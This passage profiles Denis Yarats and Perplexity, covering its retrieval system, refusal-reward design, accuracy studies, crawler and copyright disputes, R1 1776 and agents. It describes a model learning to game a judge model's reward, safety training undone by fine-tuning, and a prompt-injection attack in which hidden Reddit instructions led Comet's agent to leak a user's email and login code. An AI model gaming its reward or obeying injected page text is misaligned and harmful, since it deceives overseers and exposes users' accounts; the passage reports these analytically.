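The university's records support the newspaper's account. NYU's list of computer science theses has no entry for him in 2022, 2023 or 2024, although it includes Kostrikov's thesis from 2021 and Brandfonbrener's from 2023. NYU's *Ph.D. Achievements* lists him as Dzianis Yarats, with the Jacob T. Schwartz fellowship in 2022 and the Harold Grad Memorial Prize in 2023. The second award came after he had co-founded Perplexity, so the department evidently still counted him as a student or recent student, but neither award is a degree. He most likely left without submitting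 a thesis, though he could have submitted one after 2024. Later profiles probably changed "PhD student" to "PhD".

### From database queries to an answer engine

Around June 2022, Srinivas left OpenAI and Yarats left Meta (formerly Facebook). Yarats told Unusual Ventures that they wanted to build a search engine but didn't think anyone would fund one. They started with a narrower product that turned plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An OpenAI model wrote the query and the program ran it.

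Their demonstration used data downloaded from Twitter. A user could ask how many of Elon Musk's followers had more than a million followers, which Twitter search couldn't answer. Yarats and his co-founders showed the demonstration to Yann LeCun, the NYU professor and Meta scientist, who became an early investor.

They kept experimenting with general search on the side. By October 2022 they had an internal Slack bot that combined a search engine with an OpenAI model, and they used it for questions they couldn't answer themselves, such as how to arrange medical insurance for an early employee. In Practical AI's *The perplexities of information retrieval*, Yarats recalled that he changed the model's name in the code to a newer version, asked his old questions again and got far better answers. He placed this a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, but OpenAI released that model, text-davinci-003,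 only two days before ChatGPT, at the end of November.

ChatGPT's early users complained that it made things up and gave no sources. The Slack bot already gave citations, so the founders built a simple website around it in two days. They put it out in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, "as a joke on Twitter", in Yarats's words. The site was slow and worked badly, and they expected interest to fade over the holidays. But traffic had risen by early January, so they abandoned the database product and about four months of work.

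The name comes from the measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Yarats told NYU that perplexity is a synonym of entropy, "the uncertainty you're always trying to reduce". Strictly, it is the exponential of an entropy:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

N is the number of words, and the expression in brackets measures how poorly the model predicted each word on average. The 2017 imitation bot's perplexity of 5.47 means that its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely words. A low perplexity doesn't show that a text is true, because a popular misconception can be very easy to predict.

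### How the system puts an answer together

Without retrieval, a language model generates answers from patterns stored in its parameters during training. Those answers can't cover later events, frequent retraining is expensive, and readers can't see where a statement came from. A retrieval-grounded system first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer from them.

Yarats described the sequence to Practical AI. The system retrieves relevant pages, combines their contents into a readable answer, and attaches citations to individual sentences. Each request uses at least ten models, most of them small and limited to one job. Embedding models turn the question and the documents into lists of numbers, so the system can find passages close in meaning even when the wording differs. Ranking models put the candidates in order, and classifiers sort requests, for instance by type. The large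 model then receives the question with the best passages and writes the answer.

Perplexity uses the small models to reduce response time and cost. The first version took three to five seconds to answer, which Yarats considered very slow because people were used to instant results from Google. A simple question doesn't need the largest model, so he wanted the system to send each query to the smallest model that could handle it. But he warned against having too many specialised models, because each one needs its own testing and retraining.

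He also thought the large model made search easier. A conventional engine has to put the right link near the top, because people read only a few results. A language model can read all the retrieved passages and ignore the useless ones, so Perplexity didn't need ranking rules as elaborate as Google's. This is plausible for irrelevant pages, but less so for pages that are relevant and wrong, because the model can't rule those out by relevance alone.

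According to Yarats, Google's Jeff Dean, another early investor, had told him that Google had always wanted to build something similar but had never reached the accuracy needed for so many users, since even a 1% rate of invented answers would leave a great many of them unhappy. Older systems avoided inventing answers by pasting extracts together, but Yarats called the result "a Frankenstein".

### Training a model to refuse

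Retrieval doesn't force the model to use the passages it is given. If they don't contain the answer, the model can still produce a fluent one from its parameters. Yarats told Unusual Ventures in 2024 that Perplexity dealt with this in post-training, the further training of an existing model, by choosing a reward that teaches the model to decline when the sources offer "no support". He added that hallucinations might be acceptable in other products because they make those products more engaging.

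He described the aim and not the formula, but a simple invented scheme shows how such a reward works. Give the model 1 point for an answer that the passages support, 0 for refusing and −3 for an answer they don't support. If the chance that its answer is supported is p, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. Below that, refusing scores better, and training makes refusal more probable. Without the penalty, answering never scores worse than refusing, so the model learns to guess. With a very large penalty it learns to refuse questions it could have answered.

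A person or a program also has to judge whether the passages support the answer, and as with the 2017 bots' points, training improves whatever the score measures. If the judge is another model, the answering model can learn to write sentences that this judge accepts, whether or not the passages support them. Even a perfect judge would only check the answer against the passages, so a faithful summary of a false page would still get the top score.

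Citations have the same limit. If someone asks whether a health plan covers dental treatment, the product may answer yes and link to the insurer's website. But the page may be out of date, describe a different plan, or list dental coverage that starts only after a year. In each case the answer is wrong even though the citation is real, and independent tests later found errors of this kind. The link makes the mistake much easier to find, because the reader can open one page instead of starting a new search. But the reader still has to open it, and Yarats described the product's main attraction as sparing people from reading through the sources themselves.

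## Perplexity's disputes and open models, and what Yarats has said about risk, 2024 to 2026

Readers can check Perplexity's answers by following its links, and in 2025 two groups of journalists did so at scale. In March, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

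Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. Perplexity's free version did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Perplexity's paid version identified more articles correctly than the free one, but it also gave more wrong answers because it more often guessed instead of declining, which a reward for refusing is meant to prevent.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Perplexity again did best, with significant problems in 30% of its answers, and Gemini did worst, at 76%. The broadcasters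 compete with these products for readers, so their grading should be treated with some caution, but that competition doesn't explain the gap between Perplexity and Gemini.

Perplexity's own figures look much better. In February 2025 it reported that its Deep Research tool scored 93.9% on SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions with a single undisputed answer. Such questions suit a search tool because many pages repeat the answer. Tracing an excerpt to one particular article or summarising a developing story is harder.

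In 2024 Yarats described Perplexity to Practical AI as "the fastest way to get the most accurate answers". The 2025 tests support the claim about accuracy relative to rival products, but Perplexity was still far below the 99.9% that, by his account, Google had wanted before releasing such a product. The models behind these tools have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the error rates are probably out of date.

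### Crawlers and robots.txt

Perplexity can only cite pages that it or a supplier has fetched. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list which automated programs may fetch their pages, but nothing enforces it.

In June 2024 Forbes accused Perplexity of publishing a story that largely copied Forbes's reporting and barely credited it. Srinivas conceded that the feature had "rough edges" but said that Perplexity aggregates information and does not plagiarise it. Later that month Wired reported that Perplexity was using an undisclosed address to fetch pages from which Wired's publisher had blocked Perplexity's crawler. Wired also set up a page containing one sentence and asked Perplexity to summarise it. Perplexity produced a story about a girl following glowing mushrooms through a forest, and the server's logs showed no attempt to open the page. Srinivas denied that Perplexity ignored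 robots.txt and said that it also relied on outside crawlers.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, ran a more controlled experiment in August 2025. Its engineers registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents, which it described in detail. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from other addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day.

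Perplexity called Cloudflare's report a publicity stunt. It said that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling. Perplexity may well be right about the volume of traffic, but misattribution doesn't explain how it knew what was on the new domains. Fetching pages for users does explain that. However, this is an argument that robots.txt shouldn't apply to such visits, and it doesn't answer the charge that Perplexity disguised them. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, because it sells tools for blocking bots.

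### The lawsuits

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity on 21 October 2024. Dow Jones (2024) accused Perplexity of "freeriding" on publishers' work and quoted its slogan, "Skip the Links". Britannica (2025), which sued with Merriam-Webster in September 2025, quoted the same slogan. The publishers object that Perplexity spares people the trouble of reading the sources, which is also how Yarats describes the product.

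The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in late 2025. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that CNN sued on 28 May 2026, alleging that Perplexity had copied more than 17,000 of its stories, videos, images and other works. CNN also makes a trademark claim, because Perplexity sometimes attributed invented statements to CNN. Three Japanese newspapers have sued as well.

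A Perplexity spokesperson replied to CNN, "You can't copyright facts." In the Dow Jones case, the company argued that copying works to build a searchable database has long counted as fair use. In the Times and Tribune cases, it said the newspapers had given no supporting facts for 3,234 of the 3,240 works in the suit.

Perplexity also argues that the user, not the company, is responsible for any copying in an answer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), it blamed "highly atypical, litigation-driven" prompts for the examples in the complaint. The argument resembles a copy shop's defence that the customer pressed the button. It is stronger when a user pastes in a web address and demands the full text than when a user asks a general question, because a general question leaves Perplexity's system to pick the article and decide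 how much of it to reproduce.

Reddit's October 2025 suit is more about access than copying. Reddit (2025) says that three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, got past Google's defences and took Reddit material from almost three billion pages of search results in two weeks. The figure is for the scrapers, not Perplexity. Reddit also says it tested Perplexity with the equivalent of a marked banknote, a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the post's text within hours.

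The legal question is whether this broke the US ban on circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity objected to what it called a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, and said that buying scraped data is not circumvention.

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. The defendants had argued that Google's system can't control access if anyone can read the same results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared the system to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented the system, since Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust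 enrichment and unfair competition but let a conspiracy claim stand. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Reddit still has to prove them. A California court had dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi, partly because Google said too little about its licences.

By early December 2026, no US court had decided whether Perplexity had infringed anyone's copyright. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California, but she ruled only on where the case belonged. She later set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for expert evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026 in Dow Jones* (2026). In the Times and Tribune cases, the parties proposed waiting until September 2027 to start arguing for a decision without trial.

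None of this shows that Yarats had a personal role. Washington Square News described the disputes in its October 2025 interview with him but printed no comment from him on them.

### R1 1776

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run or change. R1 refused to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated official positions. Perplexity wanted to use the model, and in February 2025 it released a modified version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

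Perplexity described the procedure in *Open-sourcing R1 1776*. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and engineers used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions about those topics in several languages. They ran the classifier over questions from users who had given permission and collected about 40,000 prompts. Perplexity said the hard part was finding factual answers to these prompts that included sound written reasoning. It then post-trained R1 on the prompts and answers by supervised learning, the method also used in the first stage of the 2017 bots' training.

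Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 further questions, and human annotators and other language models judged whether it evaded them. The company reported that R1 1776 answered freely and that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. Perplexity made these measurements itself and had also chosen the topics.

Can Rager, Chris Wendler, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau tested a smaller version from outside in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Their method doesn't need a list of topics. They write the first words of the model's reply so that it starts listing subjects it should avoid, then ask about each one to see whether it refuses. They use their findings in the next round. With DeepSeek's model, they found refusals and stock answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, often with an almost empty reasoning step.

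At full precision, R1 1776 mostly gave uncensored answers, but when the group ran a quantized copy, the censored answers came back. Quantizing a model stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory, and many people run large models this way. A likely explanation is that post-training had changed the parameters only slightly. If training changes a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503 and the quantized copy keeps two decimal places, both values round to 0.50 and the change is lost. The training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it, and testing only the full-precision model would have missed this.

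The company's later open-weight releases include BrowseSafe, which detects malicious instructions in web pages, and the pplx-embed models for search.

Yarats has called himself a proponent of open source, mainly for its practical benefits. Perplexity built its Sonar model on Meta's Llama, and it could not have made R1 1776 if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. He told Practical AI that a company can start with a large general model, collect data from real use, and then train small, fast models for particular jobs. Open weights make that last step much easier.

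The usual objection is that the same freedom lets people remove safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's removal of political censorship is easy to defend, but the same training method could also remove a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Yarats is not known to have addressed this objection.

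### Is a polluted web like spam?

Yarats spoke most clearly about a danger when one of Practical AI's hosts asked him about AI-generated text filling the web. A search system may retrieve such text and use it to write new answers, which may then end up on the web. Yarats called this "a technological problem" and compared it to email spam, which filters eventually brought under control. He expected a constant battle in which the generators might sometimes be ahead, but he believed the detectors would usually win because, in machine learning, telling good from bad is fundamentally much easier than producing something good.

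That is true of many tasks, such as checking a completed sudoku. It is less clearly true when the generator's purpose is to resemble the real thing. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023):

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher suspicion score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TV measures how far the two kinds of text differ overall, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The best possible detector can reach an AUROC of 0.995 when TV is 0.9, but no more than 0.68 if better models bring TV down to 0.2.

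Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up over longer texts or more samples. This helps a search engine, which can judge a whole website when a single paragraph is too short.

Liam Dugan and colleagues found in *RAID* (2024) that AI-text detectors advertised as highly accurate often failed on text from unfamiliar models or after simple edits. But Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages. So Yarats's optimism about detection looked more reasonable in 2025 than in 2024, at least for text that nobody had worked hard to disguise.

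The comparison with spam has a bigger weakness, though. Nobody wants spam, so a filter can discard whatever it identifies. An answer engine needs accurate pages, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't pick them out, because an AI-written page may be accurate and a human-written one false.

### Paying publishers

Yarats has said that publishers will need new ways to be paid, and that at least 10% of Perplexity's queries lead to a click on a source. The news publishers' complaints cite research in which AI bots send sites over 95% less traffic than traditional search does. Even if every traditional search produced one click, that would leave fewer than 5 clicks per 100 queries, less than half of Yarats's figure. Both figures may be right, because the publishers' figure covers AI bots in general and Yarats was speaking about one product. Neither figure measures how the clicks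 are divided among publishers.

Perplexity began sharing advertising revenue with some publishers in July 2024. In 2025 it added a subscription, Comet Plus, and promised participating publishers 80% of the revenue. It gave up advertising in February 2026, so the original arrangement can't be worth much now.

### From answers to actions

Asked about the future, Yarats said the system first has to get information retrieval right, then make decisions from the information, and then act on them. His example was buying riding shoes. The system would do the research, weigh the pros and cons and suggest a few pairs. Once the user said yes, it would place the order without asking for a credit card. In 2024 he thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't yet reason well enough over everything they found.

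He had good reason to put accuracy first. Someone who reads a wrong answer can still check the source, but once a system has acted on that answer, the mistake may cost money to undo. In his example, the user approves the purchase beforehand, but from a shortlist made by the same system that might have misread the reviews.

Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. Within weeks, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed how an attacker could take it over. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent followed the hidden instructions, obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both as a reply. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. BrowseSafe is one of Perplexity's defences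 against it. Detecting these attacks is harder than filtering spam, since one missed message can give an attacker access to an account.

### Catastrophic risk, alignment and regulation

Yarats has made no known public remarks on catastrophic risk from AI, alignment or regulation. His interviewers have mostly asked about the product and the company. His silence could mean that he isn't worried, prefers not to discuss these subjects, or just hasn't been asked, so it doesn't show what he thinks.

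Srinivas said in March 2026 that AI-related layoffs were part of a "glorious future", but nothing connects Denis Yarats to that opinion. Alexandr Yarats, who has given interviews as Perplexity's head of search, is a different person, so his remarks don't show Denis's views either.

### Work in 2026

In February 2026 Perplexity launched Computer, an agent for long tasks. It divides a job into parts and gives them to subagents, which can run on different companies' models. A version that works on the user's machine followed in April. The design fits what Yarats had said two years earlier, that he expected several leading models to coexist and a capable top-level model to direct various tools. He had also said that Perplexity built its infrastructure so that engineers could swap models.

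In August 2026 Perplexity hired Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning professor at NYU, who reports to Yarats. The planned research includes reinforcement learning with several agents, the setting Yarats studied with the negotiation bots. In 2017 he and his colleagues kept the bots' messages readable partly by letting only one of the two bots learn. If all the agents learn together, the researchers will need another way to keep the agents' messages readable.
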